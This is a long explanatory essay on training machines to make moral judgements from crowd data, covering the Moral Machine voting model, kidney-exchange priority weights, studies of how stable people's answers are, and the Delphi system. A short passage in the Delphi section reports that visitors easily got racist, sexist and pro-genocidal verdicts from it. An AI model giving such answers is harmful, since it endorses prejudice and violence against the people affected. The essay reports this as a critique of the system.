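Averaging voters' weights can produce a choice that none of them would have made. For example, three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) on two values. One voter cares only about the first value, with weights (1, 0), and another only about the second, with weights (0, 1). The averaged weights are (0.5, 0.5), under which the third option scores highest, although each voter would have chosen one of the first two.

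| Option | First voter's utility | Second voter's utility | Utility with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The averaged model picks the third option, which neither voter ranks first. There is a good argument that this is fair. The third option gives each voter a utility of 0.6 for certain, without either having to accept the other's favourite, whereas tossing a coin between their favourites would give each an expected utility of 0.5.

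The argument works when the values come in degrees and both voters would trade some of one for something else. Noothigattu and colleagues describe applying their approach at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. One voter might care only about how poor the recipients are, and another only about how far the volunteers drive. A fairly poor neighbourhood at a moderate distance would be a reasonable compromise.

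The average misrepresents both voters when the values are not of this kind. Suppose one person holds that a competent refusal of blood is always decisive, and another that only the patient's survival matters. A small transfusion would not be a compromise, because it violates the refusal as completely as a large one and may not save the patient. Reporting that "society prefers a small transfusion" would also be misleading, since neither voter prefers it. As with merged expert ratings in a fuzzy cognitive map, someone who sees only the average cannot tell that the voters disagreed.

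The example also raises doubts about how much voting takes place. If the two people voted only for their favourites, the third option would get no votes. If they gave two points to their first choice and one to their second, all three options would tie. The voting rule therefore matters when it is applied to the original rankings. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that it doesn't matter in their system, because any rule meeting some mild conditions, such as treating all voters alike, would accept the option with the highest averaged utility. However, the theorem applies to imaginary voters generated from the averaged model, not to the people who answered, so the outcome is settled once the weights are averaged. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, a 2022 follow-up, returns to which voting rules such a system should use.

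Averaging can produce a choice that most voters oppose. Suppose one voter has the weights (3, 0) and two others have (0, 1). The average weights are 1 and about 0.67, so the model picks (1, 0) over (0, 1), although two of the three voters favour (0, 1). A voter with large weights has more influence on the average, but her weights may be large only because she answered very consistently or because the fitting program stopped late.

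Averaging over people also gives the most influence to the countries with the most respondents. Awad and colleagues compared countries that had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. *Where Should Society Draw the Line* (2026) fits a set of 24 weights to each of 137 countries' answers and treats each country as a single voter. This prevents the countries with the most respondents from dominating, but gives a person in a small country far more influence than one in a large country. The website's data cannot show which arrangement is fairer.

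### What 98% accuracy measures

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaged model on 3,000 dilemmas and report an accuracy of 98.2% with two options, falling to 95.1% with ten. Accuracy here means the share of dilemmas in which the averaged model picked the same winner as a points-based vote among the individual voter models. The test shows that averaging loses little information and, with two options, suggests that it seldom overrules a majority of the modelled voters. Because both winners come from the fitted models, the test doesn't measure how well the models predict what real people would choose.

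The test therefore cannot be compared with METHAD's 75% on held-out cases. Noothigattu and colleagues explain that they don't know which option the 1.3 million people would have chosen collectively in a new dilemma. But they could have held back one answer from each voter and checked how often that voter's model predicted it.

"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" reports a test of the fitting step on simulated voters whose true weights were known. With 20 voters, ten features and five options, the fitted models led to the right collective choice 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% after 100. With twenty features, accuracy after 30 comparisons fell to 74.6%. Moral Machine users gave only about half that many answers, and their models had more than twenty features. Adding voters helps because random errors in individual models cancel out. With 40 simulated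 voters instead of 20, accuracy after 30 comparisons rose from 84.3% to 89.3%.

Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 answers may be too few for accurate individual models. They report that Richard Kim and colleagues later predicted Moral Machine choices better by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's model also uses other people's answers. At 412 Food Rescue, where many voters answered up to 100 questions, the individual models predicted roughly 90% of choices correctly. Those voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees who knew the work well.

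### Are forced choices considered judgements?

The website offered only two answers, so a visitor who thought that a car should ignore gender still had to let either the man or the woman die. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this restriction affects people's answers, using about 2,350 participants in the United States and Britain. One group had to choose which kind of person the car should save, while the other could also choose to treat both lives equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but in the second, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally.

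In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) point out that the word "kill" appears in the first two options but not in the third, which makes equal treatment sound more attractive. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated the problem and run a second study in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The wording affected the size of the majority, but most respondents still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%).

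Awad and colleagues also argue that people who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves when they answered. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the results. This is true, but age is hard to ignore in a picture of a child and an old man.

Their best evidence comes from sliders that visitors could adjust after a session to indicate how much each factor should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally remained strong. The most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness, social status, swerving and the choice between passengers and pedestrians. In the dilemmas, however, the same users had favoured people of high status.

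However, the sliders started at an estimate based on the user's own choices rather than at the midpoint, so anyone who left a slider alone repeated the result of the forced game. One of the nine sliders was moved by only about a third of these users. Awad and colleagues therefore looked separately at users who had moved each slider, and found the same pattern. That is a better test, but the starting position may still have influenced where people stopped.

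The two methods produce more similar results than the dispute suggests. Neither supports a car that takes gender, fitness or status into account, yet the voting model has weights for male and female athletes, executives and homeless people, all fitted to forced choices. The question of age remains unresolved, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted equal treatment while the slider users favoured the young. Even with equal treatment, the car would still need a rule for what to do, such as staying on course or choosing at random.

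Noothigattu and colleagues accept that some users may have been poorly informed or answered too quickly, and expect much of this noise to cancel out in the average. But averaging cancels only random mistakes, so any error that the question itself encourages in everyone remains. The website also almost never showed anyone the same dilemma twice, so its data can't be used to measure how often people change their answers, a problem seen in surveys on kidney allocation.

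### An unrepresentative sample

The respondents were volunteers who found the website, often because it had become popular online, and chose to play. Of those who gave their details, 27% were women, and most users were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. The voting model counts every respondent equally and does not correct for underrepresented groups.

Awad and colleagues reply that the clusters of countries resemble groupings known from earlier research on culture, which would be unlikely if the answers were mostly noise. Dividing respondents by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion never reversed a preference. When they reweighted the American answers to match the population's age, gender, income and education, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. They add that the sample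 probably resembles the people who will buy self-driving cars first.

That last point helps a manufacturer more than it helps the argument for a public vote, because the people a car may hit include children and elderly pedestrians who will never buy one. Reweighting also can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as a willingness to treat deaths as a game. For a voting model, the strength of a preference matters as well as its direction, because the car may have to choose between one elderly person and two dogs, or between one child and two adults.

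Bigman and Gray's study defends the sample better than any of these replies. They recruited respondents to roughly match the American and British populations, and those who had to choose between two groups gave answers close to the website's worldwide results. At least in these two countries, the main problem seems to be the question rather than the sample.

### When the majority is prejudiced

People in a perfectly representative sample could still share a prejudice. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine in which people must choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might show a racial bias, but it wouldn't follow that people want racist cars on their roads, let alone that such cars would be acceptable.

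Aggregating votes does not remove moral errors that voters share. If most voters value a homeless man's life a little less than an executive's, the average preserves that bias. Shared errors also remain when METHAD learns from ethics committees. Supporters of moral voting sometimes argue that aggregation makes a system better than any individual. Noothigattu and colleagues quote Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, who suggest that individuals' "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" may cancel out, but this applies only to errors that differ between voters.

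The final step makes the bias worse because the car always picks the outcome with the highest score, however small the difference. If the averaged weights favour the executive only slightly, the homeless man dies in every dilemma where the two are otherwise alike. A lottery that reflected the voters' preferences would sometimes save him.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a related criticism. Noothigattu and colleagues conclude that their system can arguably make "credible" decisions, but a credible decision is not necessarily an ethical one. When utilitarians say that people should maximise utility, they mean the well-being of everyone affected. In the voting model, however, a voter's contempt for homeless people counts towards utility in the same way as her concern for their welfare.

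Awad and colleagues write that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy" and that policymakers should not treat their data as the final word. Their case for asking the public is mainly practical, since people may refuse to buy or tolerate self-driving cars if they find the cars' rules offensive. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving decided that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues don't say that Germany should change this rule, but they warn that its government must be ready to explain it when a car kills a child to save an older person. In the accepted manuscript, they also hope that governments will hold inclusive public consultations, and expect that preferences may change once self-driving cars have killed identifiable people.

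This is a sensible role for the survey, in which public views inform a policy without settling it. But it defends the experiment better than the voting model, which turns the same answers directly into decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues apply legal constraints before the vote and hope to add ethical principles over time. They also doubt whether gender and profession should count at all. But a law like Germany's excludes certain reasons rather than selecting an outcome, so designers would have to remove the weights for age and other personal features before the car made any choice. Somebody has to decide which weights to remove, and that decision can't be left to the vote because the votes may contain the prejudice. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes "hybrid" methods, which combine lay intuitions with expert judgement. These could catch a prejudice that the experts do not share.

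### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann (2025), in *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine dilemma*, repeated the task with 34 people, using the original pictures and recording the participants' brain activity. They replicated most of the earlier choices, which modestly supports the reliability of the findings. The study doesn't answer Bigman and Gray's criticism, because participants again had only two options and the researchers told them to answer on "gut instinct".

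Other recent studies use the old answers to judge language models instead of asking people again. Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models on the dilemmas. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far each model's preferences on the nine factors are from the worldwide human averages published in 2018. A smaller distance counts as better alignment with people. But the averages include a preference for high-status characters, which the website's users did not endorse when they could set the slider themselves. A language model that ignored social status would be further from the human average on that factor, even though most people say they want status to be ignored.

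## Kidney allocation: priority weights learned from a survey, and answers that change

Some patients who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate one but isn't medically compatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. In the simplest swap, each of two patients receives a kidney from the other's donor. Computer programs search a whole pool of pairs for the combination of swaps that yields the most transplants. Often several combinations yield the same number, and the program's choice among them has nothing to do with the patients.

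*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used a survey of laypeople to break these ties. Like the Moral Machine voting model, the system learns from choices between two options, but its designers gave the learned weights much less influence. Researchers have since asked the same people similar kidney questions many times, making it possible to check how reliable the answers are.

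### Which features may count

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people, recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, to name four characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not. Age came up most often, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, had 53 in favour and 5 against, and general health had 44 and 9. The team kept these three characteristics and dropped the rest, including the fourth, having dependents, which had 18 and 5.

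This step partly avoids a problem with the Moral Machine, because people could reject a feature before anyone had to use it to make a choice. However, the instructions gave age as an example, which probably led more people to list it, as Freedman and colleagues concede. People who rejected age also had no further say.

A second group of 289 people then compared imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These features make eight profiles, which form 28 possible pairs. For every pair, each respondent chose who should get the only available kidney.

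### From choices to scores

The team turned the 8,092 choices into weights with the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every profile i has a score pᵢ, and the probability that a respondent chooses i over j is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Only the ratios between scores matter, so the team set the highest score to 1.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
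|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 0.003 |

In a choice between a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank and a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission, the model gives the older patient a probability of 0.070 / (0.070 + 0.036), or 66%, of being chosen, even though respondents generally favoured the young.

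The ratio between two scores that differ in only one feature shows how much that feature counts. A 30-year-old's score is 9 to 14 times a 70-year-old's, depending on the other two features. Patients who drink rarely have their scores multiplied by 6 to 10, and those who have had no cancer by 3 to 4. These ratios also depend on the values the team chose for each feature. If the older patient had been 40, age would presumably have counted for much less.

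The top profile scores more than four times as much as the second, which means that about 81% of respondents would choose it in a direct comparison. Freedman and colleagues point out that this doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important. The scores don't measure moral importance, because people can agree almost unanimously about a difference that they all consider slight.

### What the weights do in the exchange

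The adapted program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the profiles. It then picks the solution with the highest total score among those with that many transplants. If one pair could swap with either of two others, for example, the scores determine which of the two takes part. If one solution helps three patients and another helps two, the program always chooses the first, however low the three patients' scores. Survey respondents never weighed two patients of one kind against three of another, so the team thought it inappropriate to use the scores for that decision.

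Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching twenty times. The original and adapted programs both matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The original matched every profile at about that rate, while the adapted program matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

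The team then replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers between 1 and 0.993, keeping the order of the profiles. The matches hardly changed, so they depend on the ranking rather than the size of the scores. When everyone judges every pair, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the profiles in the same order as the number of comparisons they won. Counting wins would therefore have produced practically the same program.

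A narrow preference therefore has about as much effect as a strong one, as in the Moral Machine voting model. According to the scores, only about 60% of respondents would choose a healthy young heavy drinker over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank, but the program settles every direct tie between two such patients in favour of the younger one.

Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and do not recommend using its weights in a real exchange without input from patients, donors, surgeons and others. Their simulations tested the weights' effects, but not whether the scores predict new respondents' choices or whether the 289 people surveyed would have given the same answers a week later.

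### Asking the same people again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how often people change their answers. In two small studies, participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features rearranged to make them harder to recognise. The results cover the people who answered at least 300 questions, 19 in one study and 52 in the other.

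This is one of the hard comparisons from the second study:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours after the transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

About 63% of all answers favoured patient A. Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Average stability was 86% for this comparison, and 86% and 88% for the other two hard ones. It was at least 99% for the three easy comparisons, on which almost everyone agreed. In the first study, where patients had four features instead of five, stability on the hard comparisons was 90% to 95%.

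People varied widely around these averages. In the comparison above, 20 people chose the same patient every time, but nine had a stability below 70%. The measure also makes undecided people look more consistent than they are. Someone who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would have a stability of about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

On all three hard comparisons, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain the changes. Their answers were also less stable when the decision was close, meaning that a model fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar scores.

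In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with many more people and eight features per patient. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, these 404 departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when there were more trade-offs. People who return for several sessions may be unusually conscientious, so answers to one-off surveys could be even less stable.

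People also change their answers to moral questions that don't involve kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite an experiment by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8–20% of participants changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a paper on language models and health-care decisions, treats diverse and unstable answers as an established finding of the kidney research.

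### The limit on agreement

Suppose a judge has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but departs from it one time in ten, independently each time. Two of her answers will match 82% of the time, because she follows her view both times in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and departs from it both times in 1% (0.1 × 0.1). A model that has learned her settled view perfectly will match a new answer 90% of the time, which is more often than her own answers match each other.

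If a respondent gives an answer contrary to her own view with probability e, two of her answers to the same question match with probability (1 − e)² + e², and a model that always predicts her view matches any one answer with probability 1 − e.

| Rate of departure | Two answers match | Perfect model matches a fresh answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 99% |
| 10% | 82% | 90% |
| 14% | 76% | 86% |
| 20% | 68% | 80% |

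The rows for 1% and 14% roughly match the easy and hard comparisons in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, so the limit depends on the cases in the test. A model tested on easy cases could reach 99%, while an equally good model tested on hard cases could not be expected to exceed 86%.

Unreliable labels also make an imperfect model look worse than it is. If a person's answers depart from their settled view with probability e, a model that matches the settled view with probability a will match a fresh answer with probability a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. It is not known how often the ethicists who labelled cases for METHAD departed from their settled views, but if they did so 10% of the time, METHAD's 75% agreement on held-out cases would correspond to about 81% agreement with those views.

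The calculation assumes that departures are independent. If a judge remembers her first answer and repeats it, she will seem more reliable than she is. The same happens if something irrelevant, such as the wording of the question, influences her both times.

### Prediction and reasoning

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) fitted separate models to 15 and 40 participants from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies and tested each model on choices not used to fit it.

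| Model | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 90% | 89% |
| Bradley-Terry | 90% | 78% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% |

A Bradley-Terry model with weighted features has nearly the same form as a logistic model, so the gap between them in the second study probably comes from how the team set them up. Simple weighted sums predict well here. Average stability on the six repeated comparisons in the second study was 93%, which suggests that a model with 90% accuracy has little room to improve. This is only a rough guide because the researchers chose three of the comparisons to be easy and three to be hard.

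A model can predict a person's choices without reasoning as she does, so high criterion validity is again compatible with doubtful construct validity. The two-stage model designed by Cousins and colleagues first transforms each feature as a person might, for example by treating any number of dependents above zero alike, and then adds up the results. For one participant, the fitted model gave the first dependent much more weight than the second, and counted years of life gained only if the patient had no dependents. It predicted 78% of this person's choices, while an ordinary logistic model, which gives every additional dependent the same weight, predicted 76%. Despite their similar accuracy, the two models could give opposite advice on whether to favour a patient with one dependent or a patient with two.

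Interviews also suggest that many people don't use steady weights. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney patients. Ten applied thresholds or otherwise gave equal changes in a feature different importance. Four changed an opinion during the conversation, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. People may not follow the rules they describe, but a rule is more credible when it appears in both a person's explanation and their choices than when it appears in only one.

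Another difficulty is that a single model for everyone has to give the same answer to people who disagree. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained models on the pooled choices of 132 people, 30 from each, and tested them on ten more choices per person. A decision tree predicted 78% of these and a small neural network 77%. When people could also choose to flip a coin, accuracy fell to 64% and 67%, partly because there were now three possible answers. Keswani and colleagues compared pooled and individual models more directly in their 2025 study of 404 people. They found that a language model trained on everyone's answers made more errors than small networks each trained on one person's answers, although the models also differed in design.

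People whose answers changed more were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues measured how stable each participant's answers were and how similar the models fitted to that person's separate sessions were. One type of individual model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people below the median on both measures than for people above it on both.

### Are experts more reliable?

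METHAD and MedEthEx took their labels from ethicists, but studies of professional philosophers give some reason to doubt that ethicists' views are more settled than those of survey respondents. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups hypothetical cases in different orders, including cases about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as those of the comparison groups. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

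A second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), used the trolley problem and a puzzle about a disease outbreak whose outcomes can be framed as lives saved or lives lost. Order and framing affected philosophers no less than other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case did not reduce these effects. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later research has confirmed the findings.

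An order effect is worse for a fitted model than random changes in people's answers because, if every labeller sees the cases in the same order, it can bias all their labels in the same direction. The labellers may then agree more with one another, which makes their labels look reliable. Freedman and colleagues presented their pairs in random order, which turns most of this bias into noise that can cancel out. In GenEth, however, an ethicist enters cases one at a time, and the order in which she thinks of them could influence her labels.

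These experiments don't show how reliable ethicists are on hospital cases. Trolley problems are popular with philosophers because intuitions about them conflict, and a case where a competent adult refuses a blood transfusion may be more like one of the easy kidney comparisons.

Figures on how often clinical ethics consultants reach the same verdict on the same case are hard to find. Bioethics Today's *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation* gives an inter-rater reliability of 43% for a four-point scale, but the raters were judging the quality of consultations, not deciding cases. Kusterbeck, writing for Relias Media, describes a survey in which 95 ethics consultants and educators named 451 references they used in their work. Of these, 315 were named by only one person. Consultants who use different references may still give the same advice, so neither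 figure sets a limit for METHAD.

### Noise or no settled view?

If people have settled views and occasionally slip, asking them again is a good remedy. For a judge who departs from her view 10% of the time, the majority of three independent answers matches that view 97% of the time, and the majority of five 99%. Random slips also tend to cancel out across a population. If 70% of people favour one patient and everyone slips 10% of the time, about 66% of the answers will still favour that patient. Freedman and colleagues' ranking should therefore be fairly robust to such slips.

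Boerstler and colleagues are less confident about averaging. In one hard comparison, 52.9% of answers favoured one patient, and they argue that changing answers make it hard to be certain of this result. The small sample matters more, because with 52 people the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, even if nobody changes an answer.

Their main evidence that people change how they decide comes from fitting a model to each session separately and comparing the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, only six percentage points more than models of different people. Models of a simulated judge who always followed one fixed rule agreed on 89%, so part of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session.

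Boerstler and colleagues conclude that participants changed how they made decisions between sessions. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the simulated judge never makes mistakes. A real person who held a fixed view but sometimes gave an answer that didn't match it would also produce session models that agreed less often.

Changes over time are better evidence that people's views really change, since random slips should be equally common after one day and after ten. Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (correlation −0.12). In three of four tests, models of the least stable participants also made more errors as the number of questions since training increased. Some people's views therefore seem to drift, although the overall effect is small.

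It is unclear which changes a model should follow. The more stable participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers the better labels, or they may have grown tired of reading eight features per patient, which would make their earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

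Someone may also change her answers because she thinks two patients have equally strong claims. If the survey doesn't let her record a tie, she may choose patient A on Monday and patient B on Tuesday, which looks inconsistent even though her view hasn't changed. As Boerstler and colleagues note, her indifference doesn't make the choice unimportant, because the patients care who gets the kidney.

A tie also differs from an unresolved conflict. Someone torn between the patient who has waited longer and the one who would live longer may want more time or information, whereas someone who sees a tie may be content with a lottery. This is why Dickerson and colleagues regard indecision as meaningful in its own right. A fitting program that receives only forced choices will still find the weights that best match either person's answers. The nine people whose stability was below 70% on the hard comparison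 may have had no settled view for those weights to represent.

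## Delphi and later language models trained on many people's verdicts

The Moral Machine and the kidney surveys limited people to features that researchers had chosen in advance. For example, a kidney patient's reason for drinking could not affect the result because the surveys did not include it. Delphi, a program that the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put online in October 2021, accepted free text instead. A visitor typed a few words, such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend", and Delphi returned a short verdict, such as "It's rude".

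*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi as an experiment in teaching a neural network everyday morality from a very large number of crowd workers' judgements. By the paper's 2022 revision, the public had sent Delphi's website more than four million queries.

### A bank of 1.7 million judgements

Delphi's labels come from the Commonsense Norm Bank. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the later journal version, list four existing collections that went into it:

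| Collection | Judgements | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Rules of thumb, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Social media posts, marked as offensive or not |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Clear-cut everyday cases |

People made far fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements, because a program generated many of the examples from existing ones. It reversed rules of thumb to create statements that Delphi should reject, added circumstances to simple descriptions of actions, and turned statements into questions. METHAD's developers enlarged their collection in a similar way, but started with 69 cases.

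The crowd workers were mostly educated white Americans. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) add in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that many of the situations came from Reddit, especially from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The collection therefore probably contains far more everyday disputes, such as those between flatmates, than decisions about life and death.

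Delphi is built on T5, a language model from Google with 11 billion weights. Researchers had already trained T5 on a large body of text and then on questions that require common sense, such as whether a child can safely touch a live wire. Jiang and colleagues continued the training on the Norm Bank. Talat and colleagues give the usual formula for this kind of fitting. If p(j | s) is the probability that the model assigns to verdict j in situation s, the program looks for weights that minimise

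−Σₙ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

Suppose seven out of ten people call a situation wrong and three call it okay. The sum is smallest when the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7 and "okay" a probability of 0.3. Delphi can therefore learn from people who disagree, whereas MedEthEx cannot, as *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) points out. But a visitor to the website saw only one verdict. If the program prints the most likely one, the visitor sees "It's wrong", with no sign that three of the ten people disagreed.

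### What an accuracy of 92.8% measures

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was right on 92.8% of held-out examples. Their main text describes this as agreement with crowd workers' labels, but the chart showing the figure labels it as a result from human evaluators. Three crowd workers judged whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, and the majority verdict counted. This test is lenient because someone who would have called an action rude may also accept "It's bad". But the leniency doesn't seem to explain the result, because accuracy was about the same (93.2%) in a larger automatic test.

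Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on only about 1,700 examples, 0.1% of the total. The other 99.9% added about six percentage points. Most of its success on this test must therefore come from what the model had already learned from text, or from the ease of the questions. The kind of example also mattered. Training on a mixture of bare actions ("speaking") and actions in context ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7% accuracy, while training on seven times as many examples of bare actions alone gave 87.1%.

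| Model | Accuracy on the Norm Bank |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, without examples | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5, without examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, without examples | 79.5% |
| Delphi | 92.8% |

The table supports a weaker conclusion than Jiang and colleagues' claim that language models need explicit moral teaching. GPT-3 gained more than 20 points from a few examples in its prompt, which did not change its weights, and with them it did better than the later GPT-4 did without any. Much of the gap between Delphi and the other models may therefore reflect familiarity with the kind of answer that the Norm Bank's annotators gave. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the table doesn't show how Delphi would compare with the chatbots of 2026.

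### Rewording and prejudice

Delphi's verdicts often reflected context. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations in which added details should change the verdict. Delphi's verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases by a similar amount.

Delphi's answers were less dependable when a change in the details should have made no difference to the verdict, or should have shifted it steadily in one direction. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children "reasonable", $15,000 and $15 million "okay", and only $15 billion "wasteful". Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that it called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg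 "acceptable". The fitting formula helps explain such results, because it adds up the errors for each example separately and has no term for consistency between answers to related questions.

Visitors also found it easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from Delphi. Within days the website added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it required visitors to tick three boxes before asking anything. Delphi could still score above 90% accuracy despite these failures because the score counts every example equally, so a mistake about genocide lowers it no more than a mistake about a phone call. Questions about genocide are also rare in the Norm Bank.

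To measure prejudice more systematically, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group has every right and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements. The rate was 6% for groups defined by wealth or class and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

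When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the disagreement rate fell to 0.2%, or about 16 statements. Jiang and colleagues infer that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as the state of the world. This is plausible, because "homeless people have the right to equal pay" can be read as a description of how society treats them. The two versions differ somewhat in meaning, so the change is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the answers about Christmas presents. The remaining disagreements are harder to explain, because those statements were explicitly about what rights people should have.

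The labels also limit Delphi geographically. It called eating with one's left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

### Two attempts at repair

Jiang and colleagues tried to correct Delphi with more data. They selected 78,131 queries from the website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and asked crowd workers to correct Delphi's answers. The new version, Delphi+, was also trained on these corrected answers, and it disagreed with 0.7% of the statements about rights, compared with 1.3% for Delphi. The developers chose the new cases after seeing where the model failed, as with METHAD's added refusals.

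Their other repair combines Delphi with written rules. Delphi-Hybrid takes a query such as "mass genocide for greater good", rephrases it and splits it into parts. It then collects Delphi's verdicts on all of these, along with verdicts from ten rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The program marks the pairs of verdicts that contradict each other and decides which verdicts to keep by maximising

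Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the program keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is that verdict's weight. For each contradictory pair, xᵢⱼ is 1 if the program drops at least one of the two. The majority of the remaining verdicts decides the answer.

Delphi's verdict on the original query has a weight of 3, while verdicts on its parts and from the rules each have a weight of 1. Suppose Delphi calls an action neutral and four of the lighter verdicts contradict it. Keeping all five verdicts scores 3 + 4 = 7. Dropping the neutral verdict scores 4 for the verdicts kept plus 4 for the contradictions removed, which makes 8, so the program drops it. With only two opposing verdicts, keeping all three would score 5 and dropping the neutral one would score 4, so the program would keep it.

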